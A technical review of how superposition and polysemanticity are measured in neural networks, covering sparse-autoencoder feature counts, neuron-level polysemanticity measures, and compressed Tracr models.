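Whether this is an error depends on what the true features are. Bereska and colleagues regard the growth at λ = 0.01 as spurious. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the finer latents are closer to the truth and that the model packs many similar features into nearly the same direction, in which case a small dictionary gives too low a count. The base64 latents offer some support for this conjecture, since the one for digits predicted different next tokens from the others.

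But the L1 penalty can also produce latents for combinations of features. Suppose two perpendicular features often occur together, each with strength 1. Representing them with two latents adds 2 to the penalty, while a single latent pointing halfway between them adds only √2, or about 1.41. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by adding a third latent for the combination, and ψ could rise to as much as 1.5 in a two-dimensional layer that has no superposition. For this to work, the separate latents must be inactive when the combination occurs. That is easy with untied weights and harder with tied ones, which is a reason to tie the weights when the aim is to count features.

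### How often latents fire

Researchers estimate a latent's density as the fraction of tokens on which its activation is nonzero. Densities differ by many orders of magnitude, so researchers plot them as a histogram on a logarithmic scale.

One such histogram by Bricken and colleagues has two main peaks. The peak near one token in 100,000 consists almost entirely of interpretable latents, and the one near one in 10 million almost entirely of uninterpretable latents. They think the second peak is an artefact of training the SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found no second peak in its SAEs, where the logarithm of density roughly followed a bell curve, so the shape of the histogram depends partly on the training method. In both works, larger dictionaries contained rarer latents. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that they hadn't found all the features of their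 one-layer model.

In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The smallest of these SAEs had about a million latents, so the average density was below 0.03%.

Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. A dead latent has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to F, whereas a count based on dictionary size would include it. F can't exceed the number of live latents, which is about 12 million in the largest SAE.

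Dense latents, which Sun and colleagues define as those active on more than 10% of tokens, are at the other extreme. To test whether they were an artefact, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from one layer's activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents reappeared. They conclude that the model itself contains dense signals, and they identified several, including a token's position in its sentence and the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction.

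Dense latents fire so often that they can take a large share of the total activation, which lowers F. But most of the densest ones come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a signal that takes both signs, and F counts that signal twice.

### Why density limits superposition

Density matters for the count and also affects how many features a layer can hold. Suppose M on/off features, each with density p, share N dimensions. On an average input, k = pM features are active. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible and there are many more features than dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about M/N. Only active features contribute to the interference, so a linear readout has an average squared error of about pM/N, or k/N, if positive and negative overlaps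 cancel on average.

A layer with 512 dimensions and 51 active features therefore has an error of about 0.1. If each feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, the layer can hold 51,000 features at this error. If each is active on 1%, it can hold 5,100. At 50%, 51 active features would mean a total of only 102, so each could have its own dimension.

In more rigorous results for linear readouts, the required width also depends mainly on k, and only logarithmically on the total number of features. These results show the same gap between strict and lenient standards that Ivanitskiy and colleagues found for the ReLU decoder. Shi and colleagues review a proof that the width must grow almost as fast as the square of k if the readout has to be accurate on every input. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that growth in proportion to k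 is enough if the readout only has to succeed with high probability for a given set of active features.

Toy models in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) show the same dependence. They had 100 features and 20 dimensions. When each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs (on average, at least 30 active features per input), the models dropped most of the features. When each was active on 2% or less (on average, at most two per input), they represented all 100.

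Features in the same layer can also have very different densities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the same overlap does more harm to a frequent feature than to a rare one. One would therefore expect the frequent features in a layer to be nearly perpendicular and the rare ones to overlap more.

### Layers that ψ puts on the wrong side of 1

The most serious weakness of ψ may be how it treats a layer of that kind. Suppose a layer has 150 dimensions. 100 of them represent 100 common features, each active on half of all inputs, and the other 50 represent 900 rare features, each active on one input in a thousand. Every feature has the same strength when active. Even with a perfect SAE, which has exactly one latent per feature, the rare features account for only 1.8% of the total activation. F is about 114 and ψ is 0.76, so the layer has no superposition by the usual criterion,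 even though it represents 1,000 features in 150 dimensions.

| Layer and latents | Features | Dimensions | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Four features, one with a share of 0.85, the others 0.05 each | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 common and 900 rare features | 1,000 | 150 | 114 | 0.76 |
| The first layer, with its largest latent split into three | 4 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
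| Two perpendicular features that take both signs equally | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Bereska and colleagues intend rare features to count for less, and give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features that needs only 50 effective ones. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired and F was 5,600. Discounting rare features is reasonable for measuring how a layer divides up its activity. But superposition can accommodate rare features with the least interference, so a measure that discounts them will miss much of the expected superposition. A layer with ψ below 1 can therefore still have more features than dimensions.

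The last row of the table shows an error in the other direction. Two perpendicular features don't interfere, but if each can be positive or negative, the SAE needs four latents, and ψ is 2. The opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found suggest that this happens in real language models, at least for dense signals. Researchers could correct for it by merging latents with opposite directions before calculating the shares. But toy models often learn to represent two different features in opposite directions, and this correction would merge those too. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the two latents respond to opposite values of the same property.

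Adding a single strong latent can also lower F by a lot. Two equally used latents give F = 2, but adding a third that takes 98% of the total activation reduces F to 1.1. This contradicts Bereska and colleagues, who list among the advantages of entropy that adding a feature always increases the count.

In practice, the shares are more uneven in some SAEs than in others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much of the activation on each input came from an SAE's ten most frequently active latents. The median across all the SAEs evaluated was 7.8%, but in some it was over 30%. If the ten had equal shares and another 10,000 latents divided the rest equally, F would be about 7,700 when the ten took 7.8% and 2,300 when they took 30%. The ten also tended to take a larger share in SAEs with fewer active latents per input, so a stronger sparsity penalty could lower F even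 if the number of live latents stayed the same.

Researchers could show some of this information by publishing more than one number. F belongs to a family of diversity measures called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare items. Order 0 counts every latent that ever fires, order 1 is F, and order 2 is 1/Σpᵢ², which depends even more on the largest shares. For the layer with 900 rare features, the three measures are 1,000, 114 and 104. From a gap that large between the first two, readers could tell that a low ψ might be due to uneven use. The order 0 count isn't reliable by itself, because it gives full weight to every spurious latent that fires once.

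### Latents that are not single features

All of these examples assume that the latents correspond to features. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that latents can be polysemantic, which makes F too low, or nearly identical to one another, which makes it too high. Both problems were worst among the latents that contributed most to the total activation, which also have the most weight in F.

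The set of latents also varies between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights, and found that only 30% of the latents were in common. This is a problem for the idea that an SAE finds the model's one true list of features, but less so for F, which depends only on the shares and could be stable even if the latents differed. Bereska and colleagues trained three SAEs for each configuration in their sparse parity experiments to check this.

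It is unclear how much of F reflects anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that latents from transformers with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those from trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found many latents in a copy of their model with shuffled weights, though most of the ones they could interpret responded only to a single token. Text has sparse structure, and some of it survives in the activations of a random network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead randomised and froze parts of the SAE. Such SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, according to Shi and colleagues. None of these experiments measured F, but they suggest that anyone who does should also measure it in an untrained copy of the network.

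### Comparing networks under identical settings

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits but reply that ψ is for comparing networks. They argue that changing the SAE shifts all the measurements, but that relative differences between networks analysed with the same settings are still meaningful.

This is most convincing when the networks are very similar. One experiment tracked a small network as it learned to add numbers modulo 53. The network first memorised the training examples and later suddenly began to answer new ones correctly, and F fell sharply at that moment. The architecture, task and SAE settings stayed the same, so a change in the network is the most natural explanation, although this was a single run.

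The reply is weaker for networks that differ more, because identical settings don't guarantee equally good SAEs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with the same architecture and training settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, a language model, but 72% dead latents on AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. The cause was a large constant offset in the activations. Latents pointing away from the offset never fired, so training couldn't adjust them. Two such SAEs have the same nominal D, but the maximum possible F differs greatly between them.

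The effect of a given λ also depends on the size of the activations. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each active latent, so when all the activations are ten times smaller, it removes a proportion ten times as large. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by first rescaling the activations to a standard size, and warn that their λ has no meaning otherwise. A comparison between benchmark models of different widths needs the same rescaling, or at least a check that the activations are of similar size.

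Benchmark models and language models can also differ in how dense their features are, and using identical settings doesn't remove this difference. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard SAE recovers the true features when they are extremely sparse, but that in general some of them shrink or vanish. Small algorithmic tasks tend to have dense features, and networks trained on them are the most likely to serve as benchmarks, so F is least trustworthy for those networks. If features vanish from a benchmark model's SAE, the model will seem to have less superposition than it does, and the gap between it and a language model will look larger.

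Finally, a measure that is only comparative can't justify a fixed threshold. The claim that compressed Tracr models never exceed ψ = 1 is about an absolute value, and Bereska and colleagues defend it separately, citing what happened to F and to the models' accuracy as they removed dimensions. The comparison with Pythia-70M also doesn't meet the condition of identical settings, because it used SAEs that other researchers had already trained, with 32,768 latents rather than the 100 used for Tracr.

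## How is the polysemanticity of a single neuron measured?

ψ describes a whole layer, but polysemanticity is a property of one neuron. Researchers usually measure it by looking at which inputs activate the neuron and deciding whether those inputs have something in common. The hard part is deciding when two inputs are unrelated. Each method replaces that judgement with something easier to score, and many of the methods' weaknesses come from the replacement.

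### Counting patterns in the strongest inputs

The most direct approach is to collect the texts that activate a neuron most and count the distinct patterns among them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues did this by hand for a small language model and found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list every plausible explanation of a neuron's strongest inputs, split the list into single conditions, and group the conditions by meaning. The average number of groups per neuron was 4.5 to 5.5 in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B, and 2.3 to 2.4 in Qwen3 4B. A neuron with more than one group isn't always polysemantic, because the groups can be related. One example in the paper treats causation and the use of prepositions as separate groups.

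In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sort them into a fixed number of clusters (five), and have a language model label each cluster. They score the neuron as more polysemantic the less similar the labels are. In GPT-2 XL, they found a neuron with labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, though earlier work had called it possibly monosemantic.

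This score depends on how accurate the labels are. To check them, Kopf and colleagues generated new texts to fit each label and tested whether the neuron was more active on those texts than on control texts. The average label had an AUC of 0.65 for GPT-2 XL and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is barely better than guessing. The best of each neuron's five labels had an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for Llama. Many of the Llama labels evidently don't describe what activates the neuron, so differences between them are weak evidence of polysemanticity.

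The Polysemanticity Index is an attempt to rule out patterns that arise by chance. (Its authors abbreviate it to PSI, but it has nothing to do with ψ.) Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tested it on ResNet-50, an image network. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and turned them into vectors with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. They sorted the vectors into two to five clusters and calculated three scores:

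- **Separation (S)** is the average silhouette of the patches. If a is a patch's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, this is 0.75.
- **Agreement with labels (Q)** is 1 if the clusters match the classes of the source images exactly and 0 if the two are independent.
- **Nameability (D)** is how much better each cluster matches its best text description than its second best, averaged over the clusters.

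They then recalculated each score 20 times on randomised data. If the real score is z standard deviations above the average randomised score, its calibrated value is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score at chance level becomes 0.5. The index is the product of the three calibrated values, so it is 0.125 for a neuron at chance on all three scores and 0.68 for one two standard deviations above chance on all three.

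The index separated real neurons from randomised data with an AUC of 0.987 in the network's last stage and 0.940 in the stage before. This shows that the neurons' strongest inputs have structure, but not that the neurons are polysemantic. A better test would compare neurons known to be polysemantic with neurons known not to be. D also doesn't require different clusters to match different descriptions, so two clusters of dog faces could both score well as "dog". The ranking of neurons also depended heavily on the number of patches, with a correlation of only 0.42 between rankings from 40 patches and from 50.

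The calibration of S also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar write that they randomised the data by rotating all of a neuron's patch vectors together. But a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and the silhouette depends only on distances. Calibrated S should therefore not distinguish real neurons from the rotated data, yet they report that it separated the two perfectly in the last stage. Their code probably differs from the paper's description.

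Calibration itself is still a good idea, especially for comparing networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test in which people looked at images that activated a neuron and then picked which of two new images would also activate it. When the researchers replaced the example images with nearly uninformative ones, people were still right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for another image network, ViT-B/32, because they could rule out wrong answers. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32 scored higher once the researchers subtracted each network's own chance level. The chance levels of a benchmark model and a language model could easily differ too.

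Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also hides much of what it does. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the hidden units of transcoders, which are sparse, learned approximations of MLP layers. They measured how easily a judge could match texts to the unit those texts activate. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder units on the strongest inputs, but noticeably worse on inputs from the whole range of activation. A count of patterns among the top 50 inputs is therefore likely to be too low.

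They also point out that a neuron in a gated MLP, a design common in recent language models, can have positive or negative activations, and that each sign responds to a different direction in the input. They treat the two signs as separate units. Combining them may give a count of two patterns for a neuron that has one per sign, which would make a simple benchmark network with ReLU neurons look less polysemantic by comparison.

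### Scoring a short explanation

If a neuron responds to one thing, a short explanation should be enough to predict its activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this test to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from examples of its activity. A model then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text from the explanation alone, and the score was based on the correlation between predicted and real activations. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.71).

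A low score can have causes other than polysemanticity, although this result is often cited as evidence that most neurons are polysemantic. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. The 1.7% also partly reflects GPT-4's limits as an explainer in 2023, since it wrote worse explanations than people did, and more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average.

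A high score doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning either, since the inputs that activate it most strongly may share a pattern that weaker ones lack. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Jing Huang and colleagues, applied stricter tests to GPT-4's explanations. It checked whether a neuron fires on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

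### Finding the fewest neurons that detect a feature

Sparse probing starts from a feature instead of a neuron. Researchers label inputs by whether they have the feature, such as being in French, and train a linear classifier that can use only k of a layer's neurons. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature. If it works badly with k = 1 but well with k = 3, the information is spread over several neurons.

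*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Single neurons in the middle layers often tracked the general context of a text. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When the researchers fixed a neuron that responded to French text at zero in the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while the loss on other languages almost didn't change.

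In early layers, by contrast, several neurons separated "social security" from phrases containing only one of the two words, but each also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Gurnee and colleagues consider this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. The result also fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

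The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. For one of these early neurons, 16 of the top 20 examples in a sample of 10 billion tokens were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at these top examples would conclude that it was a very specific German neuron.

Needing several neurons to detect a feature doesn't prove superposition. In the earlier example of two features turned by 45 degrees in a two-neuron layer, the best single neuron accounts for half of a feature's variance and the two together account for all of it, even though there is no superposition. A feature can also be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A one-neuron probe would do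 badly and a three-neuron probe well, even if all three neurons were perfectly monosemantic.

A successful probe on one neuron also doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, but close to 0% of the texts that activated them most contained the phrase. For transcoder units, the figure was 75.6%. The neurons' high AUC is compatible with their near-0% figure because each phrase is rare. An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2% of the texts without the phrase activate the neuron more strongly than a text with it. That is 1,200 out of every 100,000 texts, far more than contain the phrase. A probe shows whether a neuron carries information about the chosen feature, but researchers must also check what else activates the neuron.

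Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models use fewer neurons per feature on average, though some features don't change and others split into finer ones. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in another, independently trained model. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters, these shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed less selective. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their proportion falls to about 40% of what it was. An average over all neurons can hide the difference between shared neurons and the rest, and a hand-picked sample can show either pattern.

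### Overlap between responses to different concepts

A more controlled method is to choose two concepts in advance and compare a network's responses to them. For a whole layer, researchers can calculate the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors, or the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons active for both concepts divided by the number active for at least one. For a single neuron, they can divide the difference between its average activations for the two concepts by the standard deviation. If the neuron is active for both concepts and this ratio is near zero, it doesn't distinguish between them, which suggests that it is polysemantic.

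Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that much of this overlap has a simpler cause when the inputs are text. A neuron that fires for "bank" in both "savings bank" and "river bank" may be detecting the word itself. That is a single feature, even though the word has two meanings. To separate the effects of word and meaning, they compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

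| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | "bank" (lender) and "kick" |

One study used 407 nouns and verbs from texts in which people had marked the sense of each word. It measured MLP activations at the target word in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, sentences that shared only a word produced more overlap than sentences that shared only a meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

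Their summary measure, R_lex, is the difference between these two conditions divided by the difference between sharing both word and meaning and sharing neither. If sharing a word adds L to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects simply add up, then

R_lex = (L − M)/(L + M)

An R_lex of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 means that only the word contributes. The 70-billion-parameter model had an R_lex of 0.45, so the word contributed about 2.6 times as much as the meaning. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.74 in the first layer, where the word contributed more than six times as much as the meaning, to 0.29 in the last, where it contributed 1.8 times as much.

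The large effect of word form in early layers is unsurprising, because the residual stream at each position starts with the vector for that token, and Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the word itself. They argue that the effect isn't merely inherited from these starting vectors, because in every model that predicts the next token, R_lex was higher in the first layer than in the vectors themselves. But in GPT-2 it rose only from 0.713 to 0.735, and it was below both values in every later layer. This looks more like a network gradually replacing information about the word with information about its meaning. WordNet synonyms are also rarely exact, so the design probably underestimates the effect of shared meaning.

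The confound exists, but it is less clear how much it inflates measurements of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their data, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. But the data consisted of ambiguous words, and they say the figure isn't a general rate of inflation. In GPT-2, their correction for word-form neurons changed the classification of only about 10% of the neurons that the standard score had flagged as polysemantic, which they describe as a conservative lower bound.

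In a typical benchmark task, each token has one meaning. A token in a sorting program, for example, stands for the same value wherever it appears. Researchers therefore can't calculate R_lex, because there are no pairs with the same word and different meanings. A direct comparison of overlap scores would include the effect of ambiguous words in the language model but not in the benchmark, which would make the difference in polysemanticity look larger than it is. Researchers could avoid this by using only pairs of different words in the language model. They could also remove the directions that encode word form, but the result depends on how many they remove. Removing 20 directions reduced the gap between the same-word and same-meaning conditions by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it.

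A benchmark can still have a similar problem if the same token plays different roles. For example, when a network reverses a sequence, an "a" in first place and an "a" in last place move to different positions. A neuron that fires for both may seem to mix two concepts even though it represents only one, the token's identity, which is a variable in the program.

### Dropout can separate polysemanticity from superposition

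Polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls. Suppose two networks each have a layer of four neurons. In the first, each neuron represents a different feature, so the layer has four features and no polysemantic neurons. In the second, feature A raises the activation of all four neurons, while feature B raises two and lowers the other two. Every neuron in the second network is polysemantic, but the layer has only two features, and their directions are perpendicular. If one of its neurons fails, the other three still carry information about both features.

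Dropout may push networks towards the second arrangement, as Marshall and Kirchner's account of redundant coding predicts. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on sparse parity, using dropout rates from 0 to 90%. They found that the number of effective features fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to half, and fell most sharply in the narrowest networks. This fits their suggestion that redundant copies crowd out other features, since wider networks have more room.

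However, Bereska and colleagues did not measure how polysemantic the neurons were. The claim that the two properties moved in opposite directions combines their result with Marshall and Kirchner's. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the network may never have learned to compute some of the missing features, whether or not it made redundant copies of others. Researchers could help settle this by using sparse probes to find how many neurons it takes to predict each of the 12 input bits, and how many bits each neuron responds to, in the same networks for which they calculate F.

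### Measuring polysemanticity in a planted circuit

In a network with a planted circuit, the concepts are the variables of a program. A sentence encoder or CLIP has little to offer here, and Kopf and colleagues warn that their method may not capture algorithmic concepts, which are hard to put into words. But researchers know the value of every planned variable on every input, so they can adapt each kind of measure:

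| Measure | In a language model | In a planted-circuit network |
|---|---|---|
| Counting patterns | Group the strongest inputs by meaning | Group them by the values of the program's variables |
| Scoring an explanation | Predict activity from a sentence | Predict activity from one variable |
| Sparse probing | Use labelled text | Use the variables as labels |
| Overlap of responses | Compare texts about two concepts | Compare inputs that differ in one variable |

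Sparse probing needs the least change and is probably the best place to start. Small benchmarks also make it possible to test every input. With five possible tokens and six positions, there are only 15,625 sequences, so testing them all reveals rare responses that could be missed in a language model.

The main difficulty is that program variables are often related. If a program first marks every "x" and then calculates the fraction of tokens that are an "x", a neuron that tracks only the fraction will also help predict the marks. Researchers would need to compare inputs on which only one of the variables changes, or intervene on one variable inside the network. A neuron can also respond to two variables by design, for example if it fires only when both have particular values. This is the soccer-player problem again, but here researchers can see in the program which combinations the designer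 intended. A probe for the planned variables would also miss any features that training added, so researchers should report how much of each neuron's activity the variables leave unexplained.

Compressing a Tracr model squeezes its residual stream but keeps the compiled weights of the MLPs, so each hidden neuron keeps its intended role, apart from errors in its input. The compressed model could therefore have superposition in its residual stream even though its design adds no polysemantic neurons. Measuring its MLP neurons would reveal little about how well the compression had worked.

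No published work appears to have applied any of these neuron-level measures to a network with a planted circuit. The closest is *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which used SAEs to find which parts of the attention heads belonged to the circuit in four compiled Tracr models, by counting how many different latents were active for each part. The method identified them perfectly, but the test was easy because the parts outside the circuit wrote almost nothing to the residual stream. The paper also explains why some kinds of probe are hard to use on compiled models. Each model performs only one task, so no input switches its circuit off. Probes can still detect the values of variables within the task. No one has tested whether the neurons in networks trained with SIIT are polysemantic.

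## How much superposition do compressed Tracr models contain?

Compression makes some directions in a Tracr model overlap, but researchers have not yet found a compressed Tracr model with more effective features than dimensions. An uncompressed model has no superposition because of how the compiler lays out the residual stream.

### Separate axes for every variable

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that gather information from several positions become attention heads. Lindner and colleagues' main example is frac_prevs, a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are an "x". It marks every "x" with a variable named is_x. Then, for each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones and averages is_x over them. For the input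 "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler works out in advance which values each variable can take. A categorical variable, such as the identity of a token, gets one axis for each possible value. The axis for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0 (one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets one axis, which holds its value. Each variable's axes are reserved for it throughout the network, even in layers that don't use them. If each axis counts as a feature, the model has exactly as many features as dimensions. These features are all perpendicular, so WᵀW is the identity matrix.

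This layout gives a compiled model more dimensions than its information requires. Exactly one token axis is on at every position, so the token axes always add up to 1, which is also the value of a constant axis that Tracr needs for biases. The is_x axis duplicates the axis for the token "x". A compression method can remove these redundant dimensions without creating any superposition.

### How the compression works

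Lindner and colleagues compress a model with a single learned matrix, W. In the notation of the toy model, W has M columns, one for each original axis, and N rows, one for each dimension of the narrower residual stream. The compressed model multiplies each vector a layer writes to the stream by W, and multiplies the stream by Wᵀ before a layer reads it. A layer that would have read x in the original model now reads WᵀWx. Every layer uses the same W and the compiled weights stay frozen, so compressing frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to six requires training only 84 numbers.

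The loss has two parts with equal weight. The output loss compares the final outputs of the original and compressed models. The layer loss sums the squared differences between the two models' outputs at each layer, and is meant to make the compressed model follow the same steps as the original.

An independent version of this compression shows why both losses matter. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a master's thesis about recovering programs from a network's weights, compressed Tracr models of randomly generated programs to half their width. With the layer loss alone, the compressed models gave the same output as the originals only about 70% of the time on average, and some never did. Adding the output loss raised the average to 97.8%. The likely reason is that no later layer reads the last layer's output, so W can discard the program's answer without increasing the layer loss.

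Baker also showed that W can be multiplied into the frozen weights, giving a transformer with a narrower residual stream and the same outputs, apart from an initial step that compresses the input. This works because layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly. Because reading is linear, it doesn't remove interference as the ReLU with a bias does in the toy model. Only the nonlinear operations inside the compiled layers can limit the effects of interference.

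### Fourteen dimensions into six

The compiled frac_prevs model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, which include the letters, the positions, a marker for the start of the sequence and the constant. The other two hold is_x and the output. Lindner and colleagues found that the compressed model did the task essentially as well as the original with six dimensions, but performed worse with fewer.

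Dividing 14 features by six dimensions gives 2.3 features per dimension, which overstates the superposition because compression discards some of the features. The published WᵀW, for a model with eight dimensions, shows that W discarded the axes for the letters "a", "b" and "c". The program only checks whether a token is an "x", so losing them doesn't affect its output. That leaves 11 features in eight dimensions, or about 1.4 per dimension instead of 1.75.

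The variables that matter most for the task (the token "x", is_x and the output) mostly had their own dimensions. The main exception was that is_x and the token "x" shared part of their space. Lindner and colleagues think they overlap because they carry nearly the same information. Counting them as one feature reduces the ratio to 10/8, or 1.25.

Most of the remaining overlap was among the position features. A token has only one position, so two position features are never on together, and the error that makes superposition harmful for independent features can't occur between them. Some of the overlap may cause no error even for a linear readout. If a position variable has five values and the constant is available, the fifth value is 1 minus the sum of the other four, so it doesn't need its own dimension.

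The five positions could also arguably be counted as one feature. The model would then need six features: the token "x", the start marker, the constant, the position, is_x and the output. By that count, a six-dimensional model would have one feature per dimension and no superposition. However, counting position as one feature doesn't show that the compressed model stores it as a single number.

To check whether any method of compressing 14 dimensions into eight would give a similar result, Lindner and colleagues also compressed the model with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. The learned W kept the variables that the program needs and dropped the irrelevant letters, whereas PCA did not single out those variables.

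Small overlaps in WᵀW can also be noise that training did not remove. Baker tested this with a sorting program at full width, where no overlap is needed. W started as the identity matrix plus noise, and some of the noise remained after training. When Baker trained on random vectors instead of real token embeddings, W did converge to the identity, but the models' accuracy fell. Comparing WᵀW with that of an uncompressed run would therefore help distinguish superposition from leftover noise. Noise probably doesn't explain the frac_prevs result, because the overlap is concentrated among the positions, where one would expect it, and because Lindner and colleagues trained for much longer than Baker did.

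### Correct answers from a different encoding

The second program that Lindner and colleagues compressed, sort_unique, sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each token, an attention head and an MLP count how many tokens are no larger, which gives the token's place in the sorted list. The program stores this place in the variable target_pos. A second attention head then moves each token to its place.

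The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. For vectors of equal length, this means that the squared length of their difference is 40% of either vector's squared length. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the variable target_pos. The original model encodes it as a one-hot vector, with an axis for each place in the list, but the compressed model used only one dimension, apparently storing the place as a number.

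This kind of compression reduces the number of features. Several on/off features became one numerical feature, so the model could fit into a narrower stream without representing more features per dimension. A researcher who divided the original number of axes by the compressed width would mistake this for superposition.

The change also makes the model less useful as a benchmark, because the compiler's labels for what each direction means are no longer right for target_pos. How much this matters depends on the test. If the same head still moves the tokens, we can still use the original program to score a method for finding important attention heads, but not a method for finding the direction for "third place", because there may be no such direction. The change also loses information for linear readouts, since a weighted sum of the one-hot axes gives the place as a number but can't turn that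 number back into one-hot axes.

Researchers who need networks with the same algorithm but different weights can avoid this compression. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hard-coded six RASP solutions for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They generated 100 variants of each solution with a training method that constrains the algorithm. The internal representations of variants of the same solution were approximately linear transformations of one another. The encoding of target_pos in the compressed sorting model does not meet that standard, at least in one direction.

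### Reversal and sorting

Lindner and colleagues showed which directions overlapped but did not calculate an overall amount of superposition. Bereska and colleagues calculated it for two other compiled programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. The sequences had at most five tokens, drawn from the numbers 1 to 5. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions.

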